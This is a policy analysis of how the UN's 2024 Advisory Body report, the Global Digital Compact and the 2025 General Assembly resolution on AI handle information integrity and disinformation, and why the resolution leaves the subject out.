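# Information integrity in the UN's AI governance process: the 2024 Advisory Body report and the 2025 resolution

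## What the UN means by information integrity, and the documents involved

Information integrity is the United Nations' term for the quality of the information people rely on. UN officials consider disinformation, misinformation and hate speech the main threats to it. Since 2023, they have warned that generative artificial intelligence, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, makes those threats worse.

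The UN has addressed information integrity unevenly in its work on governing AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, listed AI-enhanced disinformation among the technology's newer risks in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It also proposed an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Eleven months later the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, created a panel and a dialogue. The four-page resolution that established them, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains neither the word "disinformation" nor the phrase "information integrity". Member states had, however, already made commitments on information integrity in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

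### Disinformation and misinformation

Governments have never agreed on a definition of disinformation. In *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, Irene Khan (2021) called the concept "intrinsically political" and warned that loose definitions endanger free speech. She was writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. UN authors have had to use their own definitions, which differ on whether a falsehood must be intentional to count as disinformation, a point that matters a good deal for AI.

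Khan defines disinformation as false information spread intentionally to cause serious social harm, and misinformation as false information spread unknowingly. Secretary-General António Guterres took much the same view in the United Nations' *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights* (2022), where he found three recurring elements: the information is inaccurate, its source intends to deceive, and the purpose is serious harm. In the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda Policy brief 8* (2023), he kept these elements but dropped the word "serious", and he distinguished disinformation from misinformation by intent.

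In 2020, two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, had defined disinformation differently, as any false or misleading content that can cause specific harm, whatever the motive. In his 2022 report, Guterres cited this definition alongside Khan's and called the two similar, but they are not, because only Khan's depends on intent.

Disinformation is better defined by intent, as false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. This definition separates lying from being wrong, a distinction that human rights law requires. The United Nations report cites a finding by the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, that a state violates those rights if it prosecutes journalists for false news merely because the news was false. The drawback is that intent is hard to prove. Guterres conceded in 2023 that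 disinformation and misinformation can be hard to tell apart in practice, because people pass on deliberate lies in good faith.

### How the definition of information integrity changed

In the 2023 policy brief, Guterres defined information integrity as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity* (Yadav, Wanless and Lai, 2026) traces those three nouns to information security, where they describe the data in a closed computer system. In this sense, a database has integrity if its records are correct and nobody has tampered with them.

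The brief also proposed a code of conduct, which became the Global Principles for Information Integrity. Guterres launched them on 24 June 2024. The Global Principles describe information integrity as "a pluralistic information space" that supports human rights, peace and a sustainable future (United Nations, 2024). The opening paragraph adds an ecosystem in which people enjoy full freedom of expression and everyone can obtain accurate, reliable information. This description keeps accuracy and reliability from the 2023 version but drops consistency. The larger change is that it treats integrity as a property of the whole environment in which information circulates, rather than of the information itself.

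The UN Department of Global Communications' *From Principles to Practice* (2025) continues in this direction by listing restrictions on press freedom among the risks to information integrity. A government that closes a newspaper damages information integrity in this newer sense, even though closing it falsifies nothing.

Yadav and colleagues prefer the 2023 wording. They argue that its successor is hard for policymakers to apply because it mixes qualities of information, such as accuracy, with the results people want from it, such as free expression. This is a fair criticism of the drafting. But the 2023 definition has a weakness too, because when applied outside databases it encourages people in authority to rule on what is accurate. Guterres noted in 2023 that many states had used information integrity as a pretext for restricting reporting and targeting journalists and opponents.

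The Global Principles are mostly recommendations to technology companies, AI developers, advertisers, news media, researchers, states and the UN itself. They are grouped under five headings: healthy incentives, public empowerment, transparency and research, free and pluralistic media, and societal trust and resilience. The UN asked AI developers to open their models to independent audits and to build tools for content provenance, a verifiable record of where an image, video, audio clip or text came from and how it was altered. It asked states to refrain from internet shutdowns. UN officials consulted governments, companies and civil society on the document, but the General Assembly did not adopt it, and it is not legally binding.

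### Four cases

Suppose someone fabricates footage of an electoral official announcing that polling stations have closed early, and posts it on the morning of the vote. The footage is false, its maker wants voters to believe it, and some of them stay at home. This is disinformation under every UN definition, and it damages information integrity in both the old and new senses. AI makes the forgery cheaper and more convincing, but it would still be disinformation if someone made it with ordinary editing software. People who believe the clip and forward it out of alarm are spreading misinformation. Khan pointed out that they lend credibility to the original lie.

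A chatbot that confidently tells a voter the wrong closing time for the polls does harm similar to that of a lie, though no one intends to deceive. Engineers call such invented answers hallucinations or confabulations, and *Governing AI for Humanity* lists them separately from disinformation. Under the intent-based definitions, the error is not disinformation. It is misinformation if that word covers all false content that spreads without intent to deceive. The 2023 brief's narrower wording refers to people who share falsehoods in good faith, so it does not fit a program, which cannot act in good or bad faith, but it does fit a voter who repeats the wrong time to a neighbour. Under the ITU and UNESCO definition, which ignores motive, the chatbot's answer might even be disinformation.

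The damage to information integrity is much less doubtful. In the Global Principles, the UN asked developers to publish data on hallucinations, and the UN Department of Global Communications warned in 2025 that people increasingly rely on AI tools without being able to judge whether the answers are true. An institution that looked only for disinformation would miss this problem.

A deepfake is a synthetic recording that makes a real person appear to say or do something that never happened. If a comedian makes one of a finance minister singing about dodging taxes, the content is deliberately false, but the comedian expects the audience to get the joke. Guterres wrote in 2022 that no definition of disinformation should unduly restrict satire or parody, and Khan observed that such expression does not fit a simple test of true and false. So the clip is not disinformation. Under the 2023 definition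 of information integrity, it is still a small defect because it is inaccurate, whereas under the 2024 definition it is part of the free expression that a healthy information space should contain, which is surely the better answer.

Somebody who cuts off the clip's caption and reposts it as news is spreading disinformation, even though the clip itself hasn't changed. Provenance records and labels help in this case if they stay attached to the file. The terms are less helpful in the case of a satirist who labels nothing and enjoys fooling people.

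Leaks of genuine material are the hardest case for these definitions. If a foreign intelligence service steals ten thousand emails from a political party and releases the forty that embarrass it, every email is genuine, so the definitions that require inaccurate information do not apply. One could argue that the selection is misleading, which is enough for the ITU and UNESCO definitions. Khan recorded an academic term, "malinformation", for genuine information shared to cause harm, but her own working definitions cover only false information. She also excluded states' campaigns against the populations of other states from her report because the subject was too complex for the time she had.

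Information integrity does not settle the matter either. The leak does little damage to it in the 2023 sense, since the emails are accurate, but probably does some in the 2024 sense, because a foreign state is manipulating an election debate. The Global Principles also affirm people's right to receive information, and voters may have good reason to read those emails. If a party employee had released the same forty emails, many people would call it whistle-blowing. The UN asks states to abstain from information operations that wilfully spread disinformation or harness hate speech, but a leak of accurate emails need not do either, which leaves a gap in the advice.

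An approach that Guterres described in 2022 works better because it focuses on the actors and their behaviour instead of the content. The European Union's term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) follows the same logic. It refers to coordinated, deceptive efforts by foreign actors to influence a society's public debate. The term would cover a state that stages a leak and hides its role, even if every leaked document is real.

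### The three documents and their legal weight

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) for twelve months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, with backgrounds in government, business and civil society. They served in a personal capacity, so those who worked for governments did not commit them to anything. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. The members described it as a "majority consensus" and said that each of them should not be expected to endorse every point. The report is expert advice and does not bind states or the Secretary-General.

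The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a text by governments. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 22 September 2024, as an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a broad declaration on international cooperation. Even so, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the countries that proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty, but the Assembly decided not to act on it, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024). In the Compact, member states decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left their design for later.

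The UN General Assembly set out that design in resolution 79/325 (the 2025 resolution), which it adopted on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 members are to write a yearly assessment of existing research. It also established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and other participants that lasts up to two days. Both cover only non-military AI.

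None of the three documents binds states as a treaty would. On most questions the UN Charter allows the Assembly to "make recommendations", according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Most of its resolutions and declarations create no mandatory legal obligations. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* explains that this is often because international organisations use vague language to reach consensus. Adoption without a vote also leaves no tally of supporters and opponents, so a government could let through a paragraph it disliked.

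The Assembly has more power within the UN itself, where it approves the budget and can create bodies and assign them work. The 2025 resolution created the Panel by stating that the Assembly "establishes" it, and asked the Secretary-General to arrange staff support. It therefore has practical force inside the UN, but it imposes no rules on AI companies or on what governments do about disinformation at home.

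### Naming, recommending and mandating

The Advisory Body included disinformation in its list of risks. This acknowledged that the risk exists but did not by itself assign anyone a task.

A recommendation also specifies an action and who should take it. For example, the UN recommends that AI developers adopt watermarks and labels, and that states avoid internet shutdowns. Developers and states may decline to follow these recommendations.

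A mandate is a decision by which member states direct the UN's work, as Global Issues' *UN80* (2026) explains. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), the Secretary-General's review of the system, describes mandates as the "property and responsibility of Member States". In a resolution, they normally appear in the numbered operative paragraphs, which decide, request or establish something, and not in the preamble. The Assembly has given a mandate on disinformation before. In resolution 76/227, of 2021, it requested a report on countering disinformation, and Guterres wrote his 2022 report in response. In the Global Principles, the UN promised to set up a central unit in its Secretariat for risks to information integrity. This was not a mandate, because UN officials were making a promise about their own work in a document that member states had not adopted.

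The mandates in the 2025 resolution are broad enough to cover disinformation without naming it. In operative paragraph 1, the Assembly charged the Panel with assessing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. In paragraph 4, it gave the Dialogue a list of topics that includes human rights and the social and ethical implications of the technology. This wording does not require either institution to address disinformation.

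## How the Advisory Body described AI-driven disinformation

The 100-page final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says little about disinformation. It mentions the subject in the executive summary, one sentence of the section on risks, a table of vulnerabilities, an expert survey and part of a text box on AI's effects on society. The sentence on risks, in paragraph 19, is the bluntest: "AI-generated disinformation threatens democratic institutions." The report gives no evidence for this claim there, and does not explain which institutions are threatened or how the damage occurs.

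The executive summary is a little more informative because it refers to both the creation and the dissemination of disinformation, which are separate problems. Generative AI makes a forged video cheap to produce, while recommendation algorithms and automated accounts affect how many people see it. A developer's watermark on a model's output may help with forgery but does not slow the spread of disinformation.

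The text box, which comes closest to an explanation, describes deepfakes, voice clones and automated disinformation campaigns as a serious threat to elections and social trust, and mentions foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). It also describes "closed loop information ecosystems", in which AI uses personal data to keep showing people similar content. According to the text box, these could make societies more tolerant of violence towards others. This danger doesn't require false content, so it concerns information integrity more than disinformation.

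### Changes from the interim report

The UN launched the Advisory Body's interim report on 21 December 2023 (UN, 2023). Carme Artigas, one of the body's two co-chairs, said in UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI* that earlier initiatives, including South Korea's regulation of deepfakes, had helped the members agree on the report.

The interim report described AI-enhanced disinformation mainly as a danger to elections, saying that it threatens the process of choosing public officials. The report also warned of a threat to "political processes, including democratic ones", which covers politics in autocracies too. The final report's phrase, "democratic institutions", is broader than elections because it could include courts and parliaments, but it excludes autocracies.

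The 2024 report leaves out a useful observation the Advisory Body made in 2023, that some risks are "more a product of humans than AI" and that deepfakes and hostile information campaigns were merely the latest example of people using a technology for malevolent ends. This observation draws attention to the people who run a campaign, regardless of the software they use.

The interim report listed disinformation beside autonomous weapons as a threat to international and national security. The final report kept autonomous weapons in this category and added policing, border control, organised crime and terrorism, but removed disinformation without giving a reason. The change may have been meant to avoid repetition, since information integrity had its own line in both reports' tables. The final report's reference to foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) shows that the Advisory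 Body still had hostile states in mind.

### Who is at risk

The Advisory Body's members thought trying to list every AI risk would be "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too quickly. They therefore sorted risks by who or what could be harmed. This vulnerability-based approach focuses on who is at risk, where they are, and who should be accountable, whereas a conventional list starts with the type of risk, such as a risk to safety.

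The final report's table has four groups: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Information integrity is under politics and society, with misinformation, disinformation, deepfakes and personalised news as examples. Democracy and social cohesion are listed separately in the same group, while freedom of expression is under individuals.

In the example of the forged announcement that polling stations have closed early, officials who ask only what the risk is will identify a fake video. If they ask who is at risk, they may find that the forger targeted speakers of a minority language who have no local newspaper to check it against. They would also notice the electoral official whose face the forger used and the candidate who loses votes. The speakers need a correction in their language, the official needs the fake removed, and the candidate needs a way to contest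 the result.

The Advisory Body did not examine disinformation in the way it examined risks to children, which have a separate box covering privacy, product design and impact assessments. For information integrity, the table lists society as a whole, a category too broad to identify who is at risk.

### The expert survey

The final report supports its warning mainly with a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology ran it for the Advisory Body from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. They rated their concern about 14 areas of harm on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned).

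Damage to information integrity came first. Some 78% of the experts were concerned or very concerned about it, against 75% for states' use of AI in armed conflict and 74% for inequality in the control and ownership of AI. It was also the only area in which more than half of them, 51%, chose the highest rating. But the lead over armed conflict amounts to about ten people, and the order changes from one group of respondents to another, as these average ratings show:

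| Respondents | Information integrity | State use in armed conflict | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western group (175) | 4.28 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| All other regions (173) | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| Africa (67) | 4.23 | 4.45 | 4.29 |
| Asia-Pacific (63) | 4.13 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (30) | 4.03 | 4.43 | 4.20 |
| Women (155) | 4.43 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
| Men (191) | 4.02 | 4.05 | 3.95 |

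The Western group is a UN category that covers western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. Respondents from these countries put information integrity first, while the other respondents together put it third. Information integrity was one of two areas, out of 14, that worried the Western group more than everyone else.

In the regional figures, concern about disinformation was not concentrated in rich countries. African experts rated it almost as highly as Western experts did, but were more worried about armed conflict. Experts from Asia and the Pacific rated it above both of the other areas in the table. Women's and men's ratings differed by 0.41 points, compared with a difference of 0.15 between the Western group and the rest. Experts who had trained or developed AI systems were somewhat less worried about information integrity than those who had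 not.

The survey may have been the most comprehensive global scan of AI risks to date, as the UN's library record for the Advisory Body's report describes it, but its sample was not representative. The organisers invited people from their own networks and the Advisory Body's, including participants in its consultations, and then used referrals to find more experts in regions often left out of such discussions. Some people may therefore have influenced both the survey result and the text box on disinformation.

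The organisers asked how concerned the experts were that harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. An expert who thought disinformation was already terrible, but unlikely to get worse, could honestly have answered "not concerned". The survey therefore records expectations for the period up to November 2025. It doesn't show how much damage AI had done by May 2024 or which risk matters most in the long run. The category also included impersonation, so some respondents may have been thinking of fraudsters who clone a relative's voice. Elections may also have put the subject in people's minds, since India was in the middle of a general election that month and the United States had one due in November 2024.

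### The proposed remedies

The text box headed "Disinformation and trust" in the Advisory Body's final report lists a fairly full set of measures, beginning with verification and deepfake detection. Detection software estimates whether a recording is synthetic by looking for traces that AI generation leaves in the file, but it cannot determine whether the recording deceives anyone. It would flag a comedian's deepfake of a finance minister and pass a genuine recording of a riot reposted with the wrong date.

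The next measure in the box is rapid notice and take-down, in which a platform quickly removes an item after somebody reports it. The box also includes a proposal to protect people who are not public figures from fraudulent, defamatory or abusive deepfakes of themselves, and a note that sexualised deepfakes may be a form of gender-based violence. Limiting this protection to private individuals leaves room for satire of politicians, but a candidate shown in a forged confession would have to rely on the general take-down procedure.

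According to the box, voluntary labelling of deepfakes by companies and tools for users to flag malicious ones are good first steps, but "binding commitments" are needed too. The box does not specify who would be bound or by what. A treaty would bind states, which would then have to pass laws for companies, whereas a contract or an industry code could apply to companies directly.

Common standards for content provenance would help platforms everywhere to recognise synthetic or altered images, video and audio. In a typical system, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, and other software can later check the signature. This works well for confirming that a broadcaster's footage came from the broadcaster. It is much weaker against forgers, who can use software that writes no record or can remove an existing one. A missing record is not evidence of forgery, because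 most honest files have no record either. The box also leaves out text, which is most of what chatbots produce.

The most ambitious proposal is for governments and companies to share information in real time, so that platforms can remove deceptive content or foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) before it goes viral. The box also recommends slower preventive work, such as public awareness campaigns, media and digital literacy, support for fact-checkers, and training for people who counter foreign manipulation. These measures carry the least risk of censorship because they don't remove content, but they would do little against disinformation that appears on the morning of an election.

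### Take-down and freedom of expression

The take-down proposal covers material that is likely to mislead people and so cause harm or "societal divisions". It also covers content that promotes war propaganda, conflict or hate speech, whether or not it deceives anyone.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject, permits a state to restrict expression only by law and only where necessary to protect the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit war propaganda, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

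Parts of the proposal fit this law reasonably well. Article 20 provides a clear basis for restricting war propaganda and incitement, and removing a false notice about polling hours would protect other people's right to vote. "Societal divisions" is much harder to defend because it is not one of the interests in Article 19. A government could try to bring it under public order, but elections, strikes and arguments over abortion all divide societies, and the treaty is partly meant to protect them. The requirement of deception narrows the category, but not enough, because an honest mistake can also be "likely to deceive". The Human Rights Committee has found that states may not prosecute journalists merely because their news was false.

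Suppose police fire on a demonstration and a local group posts a video reporting nine deaths. The interior ministry says four people died and reports the video as deceptive and divisive, and the platform removes it within the hour. If an inquiry later finds that eleven people died, the correction will come too late. Take-down is useful against forgeries because it is fast, but that speed leaves no time to check whether the ministry is right.

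When officials and companies exchange reports in real time, a platform may find it hard to refuse a ministry that also regulates it. This makes it much harder to argue that the platform is only making a private decision to remove posts under its own rules, although a private company's decision is not automatically a restriction by the state.

After describing real-time sharing, the box acknowledges the problem, adding that "these processes should incorporate safeguards" so that nobody can manipulate or abuse them to "abet censorship". This is the right concern, but the sentence names no safeguards, such as a right of appeal, notice to the person who posted the material, court review, or publication of governments' requests. A narrower rule would be easier to justify. It could reserve rapid removal for demonstrably false content, such as false voting instructions, that threatens a specific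 and imminent harm a later correction could not repair, and leave divisive speech alone.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

None of these remedies is among the Advisory Body's recommendations. According to its opening, the box summarizes concerns and "potential initiatives" from the Advisory Body's deep dives, which were consultations with outside experts. The list of deep dives includes sessions on the impact on society and on the rule of law, human rights and democracy, but none with disinformation in its title.

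The box on disinformation is best read as a record of what the Advisory Body heard, although much of it is worded as advice, including a statement that member states "should" promote media literacy. Elsewhere, the Advisory Body made its own views clear. In a box on security, it urged states to complete negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty, and in another box it wrote "we recommend" before proposing a process to define openness in AI. It did not endorse the disinformation measures in this way.

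The seven formal recommendations concern institutions:

1. An international scientific panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, along with occasional reports on emerging risks.
2. A policy dialogue would meet twice a year to share good practice, discuss the panel's work and exchange information about serious AI incidents.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI systems, and identify gaps.
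4. A capacity development network would offer training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise afford these things.
6. A global data framework would set principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

None of the report's seven recommendations mentions disinformation or information integrity. The sixth refers to provenance, but of training data, not of the videos and text that models generate. In its press release on the report, the UN (2024) summarised all seven recommendations without mentioning disinformation either.

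The members were designing general institutions, so their recommendations do not single out deepfakes, weapons or job losses for action. The scientific panel could study disinformation as a risk, governments could discuss it in the policy dialogue, and the standards exchange would be a natural place to work on content provenance. The omission of disinformation is more noticeable in the supporting text, where the members did suggest particular subjects. For the dialogue, they mentioned the protection of children, AI's effect on the climate, open-source models and competition law. They also proposed risk thresholds and safety frameworks as an early priority for the AI office to support. They did not suggest information integrity for either the dialogue or the office, although it came first in a survey they had just published.

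### Evidence since the report

Research on AI and public opinion has advanced considerably since 2024, particularly on persuasion. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, and colleagues reported that AI systems had out-persuaded human experts, including champion debaters. In one experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) quoted their conclusion that AI is a better conversational persuader than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". Training the humans did not seem to close the gap.

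These results do not directly test the claim in paragraph 19, because persuasion and disinformation are different. A chatbot can change someone's mind with accurate facts and a good argument. Disinformation can also do harm without changing anyone's political views, as when a voter believes the forged notice about polling hours and stays at home. The two overlap when someone instructs a persuasive system to use falsehoods, which is probably the most worrying case.

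Election deepfakes are closer to what the Advisory Body had in mind. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, an AI-generated video imitating a television news report falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The video was plainly disinformation, but it evidently did not decide the result, since Connolly won by a wide margin. Her win is weak evidence of what the same video might do in a close contest, or of whether repeated forgeries make voters doubt genuine recordings. The warning that AI-generated disinformation threatens democratic institutions is therefore plausible, but there is considerably stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that its forgeries have damaged those institutions.

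## How the 2025 resolution came to leave the subject out

When governments took up the Advisory Body's proposals, they dealt with disinformation and the two new institutions in separate parts of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The passage on information integrity comes under Objective 3, on an open and safe digital space that respects human rights. Member states' decision to create the Panel and the Dialogue comes under Objective 5, on the governance of AI.

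In the Objective 3 passage, states promised to promote information integrity and to cooperate more closely against disinformation, misinformation and hate speech online. In paragraph 36, which ITU's *Information Integrity* reproduces, they asked companies to give researchers access to platforms' data, with safeguards for privacy, to build "an evidence base on how to address misinformation and disinformation". They also asked technology companies and developers to keep addressing harms from AI-generated content, using safeguards in model training, certificates of authenticity and origin, and "labelling, watermarking and other techniques".

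These measures overlap with the ones in the Advisory Body's text box, but the request about AI-generated content lists hate speech and discrimination as examples of harm, not disinformation. Only the heading and the neighbouring paragraphs connect labelling AI content with falsehood. The requests are only recommendations, and states assigned none of this work to the Panel, whose job under Objective 5 was to assess the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI in general.

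### The drafts

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the negotiation on the two institutions, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). These co-facilitators, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, held their first consultation with governments on 17 January 2025. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that delegations went through the zero draft, the first full draft of the resolution, five times in April and May.

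In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, the co-facilitators summarised what they had heard. They suggested that the Panel scan the horizon and give "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", but they named no particular danger. The paper mentions neither disinformation nor information integrity.

The zero draft of 19 March was slightly more specific. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced its 23 operative paragraphs in a commentary (ICC, 2025). Under one of them, the Panel was to identify "capacity building gaps and model biases". Model bias, a systematic skew in what an AI system produces, was the only specific fault of the technology mentioned in those paragraphs. ICC asked what the phrase meant. By June the co-facilitators had dropped it, and the Panel's task was now to synthesize research on AI's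 opportunities, risks and impacts.

The Dialogue's subjects changed more, and mostly by addition:

| Text | Subjects for the Dialogue |
|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Best practices, capacity-building, the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030), human rights, interoperability |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The same, plus linguistic and cultural diversity |
| Rev 1, 15 May | Adds digital divides, the social, economic, ethical and technical dimensions of AI, transparency, accountability, human oversight, and safe, secure and trustworthy systems |
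| Rev 2, 4 June | Arranges similar subjects as six lettered topics |
| Rev 3, 24 June | Adds a seventh topic, open-source software, open data and open AI models, and mentions high-performance computing |
| Rev 4, 17 July, and the resolution, 26 August | The same seven topics |

The entry for the first revision (Rev 1) is based on *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that tracks digital policy. CADE went through each of the Dialogue's proposed tasks, and disinformation was not among them. The second, third and fourth revisions of the UN General Assembly text do not mention the subject either.

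A fifth revision, dated 1 August, accompanied the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). Yang submitted the final draft on 18 August. A reference to disinformation could have been added and dropped at this stage only if the co-facilitators had inserted it after Rev 4 and somebody had removed it within about two weeks. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) compares Rev 4 with the adopted text and identifies a different paragraph, on future negotiations, as the most significant change.

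Governments therefore very probably did not delete the language from a published draft. The elements paper, the zero draft's operative paragraphs, Revs 2 to 4 and the resolution all lack it, and indirect evidence suggests that Revs 1 and 5 did too. A deletion would have shown that states considered the subject and rejected it, but if the term was never in the text, the subject may not have come up.

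The President of the General Assembly submitted the resolution's final draft, A/79/L.118, according to the UN General Assembly library record, though some commentary wrongly describes the United States as the sponsor. The mistake may come from resolution 78/265 of March 2024, an earlier AI text that the United States did sponsor and that the 2025 resolution recalls in its preamble.

### What governments argued about

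The negotiation was difficult, but the known disputes were about subjects other than information integrity. One was over who would choose the experts. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed an expert committee of 20, and the Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40. Rev 1 replaced both with a single panel of 40 and a separate appointment committee. Rev 2 removed the appointment committee and had the Secretary-General recommend a list for the Assembly to approve.

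Developing countries had a different complaint. In mid-June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, could not support the draft as it stood. The bloc wanted arrangements that would help its members develop their own AI policies and laws. Rev 2 had dealt with the matter in two words, "capacity gaps". A week after the report, Rev 3 spent 41 words on it, covering access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries, and added a paragraph on the work of UN agencies. The obvious reading is that the bloc's pressure produced the change, though the sequence doesn't prove it.

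According to CADE, the plan in Rev 3 for a further Assembly resolution, on AI governance itself, was also contentious. Rev 4 reduced this to negotiations on a declaration, and the adopted text reduced it further, to consultations to agree on "common understandings".

Throughout the negotiations, the co-facilitators looked for wording that nobody would oppose. In a letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) explained that they had built Rev 2 from delegations' proposed edits and their own "bridging proposals." On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated Rev 4 under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before the deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision followed, so at least one delegation presumably objected.

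### Whether anyone asked for it

The UN gave civil society groups two formal chances to speak, at a consultation on 18 February and an information session on 2 April, and took written submissions in February. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, complained that each meeting lasted only a couple of hours and that governments otherwise met alone.

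In its February submission, the digital rights group Access Now (2025) asked for a Panel grounded in human rights law. It suggested that the Dialogue concentrate on concrete issues, such as human rights and environmental risks, but did not mention disinformation. ARTICLE 19 did not mention it either, although it works on freedom of expression. Oosterlinck (2025) spoke for ARTICLE 19 on 2 April in *Informal consultations with stakeholders* and asked the Panel and the Dialogue to examine the concentration of computing power, data and money in the AI industry.

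Two days later, seven organisations and three academics and policy researchers sent the co-facilitators a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). It lists many omissions from the zero draft. The signatories wanted a role for the UN's human rights office, links to existing human rights procedures, and conflict-of-interest rules that would continue to apply after appointment. They also criticised the draft's silence on "high-risk AI uses such as predictive policing or emotion recognition". They could easily have added deepfakes or automated propaganda to these examples, but did not.

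ICC, which represents business, asked for references to intellectual property in the work of both institutions. It also wanted the Panel to summarise existing research rather than conduct its own.

Governments' public statements show a similar pattern. At the adoption meeting on 26 August, the Group of 77 (2025) named capacity-building as its first priority, followed by nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity under intergovernmental control. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the meeting and records no remark by either on disinformation. This is more surprising for the EU, since "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI)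 is its own term.

Rahimi-Midani's account of other governments' positions contains nothing about information integrity. Iran wanted member states to keep firm control over the choice of experts, the United States called for the meaningful participation of women and girls, and China promoted its own plan for AI governance.

These statements are a sample. Other organisations sent submissions in February, and a delegation could have raised disinformation in a closed session without leaving a public record. But if a large group of states had made disinformation a priority, its closing statement would probably include some sign of it. The Group of 77 used its closing statement to set out the core priorities on which it was not willing to compromise.

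### Explaining the omission

The resolution is a procedural text, meant to settle how many experts would sit on the Panel, who would appoint them, and where and how often the Dialogue would meet. Negotiators had good reasons to describe the subject matter broadly. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) offered them principles meant to "maximize their flexibility", and in June the co-facilitators moved towards a shorter text. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that Rev 2 had fewer details about both institutions than earlier versions.

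Brevity cannot be the whole explanation for leaving out "information integrity", because three weeks later the co-facilitators added open-source models and high-performance computing by name. Both are things governments want more of. None of the seven topics is a specific misuse or malfunction of AI. The list omits biased models, fraud and automated policing as well as deepfakes, so disinformation was not singled out. The resolution's drafters seem to have been readier to list benefits and general principles than particular harms.

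The Compact may also have settled the matter in advance. If states had made their promises on information integrity under Objective 3, a negotiator working on two institutions from Objective 5 could reasonably have thought the subject belonged elsewhere. This would explain why the elements paper omitted it before bargaining over the text had begun. The omission would also have suited a government that cared about disinformation, because reopening the subject in 2025 might have produced weaker language than the Compact's.

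But the negotiators did not keep strictly to Objective 5. They made human rights, which are central to Objective 3, one of the Dialogue's topics. The wording on open-source software, open data and open AI models closely follows Objective 1, on closing digital divides. Delegates could have borrowed from the information integrity passage too, especially as part of it concerns AI-generated content. The division in the Compact made it easy to leave disinformation out, but did not require it. The co-facilitators have not stated that this division was their reason, so this explanation is an inference from the structure of the two texts.

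The same caution applies to the idea that the United States kept the subject out of the resolution. Its government had certainly become hostile to terms such as "misinformation". In 2024 it had sponsored resolution 78/265, in which the Assembly encouraged watermarking and labelling to help people recognise manipulated information. But on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting "misinformation", "disinformation" and "malinformation". In July, six days after Rev 4 appeared, the White House published an AI action plan that recommended removing references to misinformation from the government's main guidance on AI risk.

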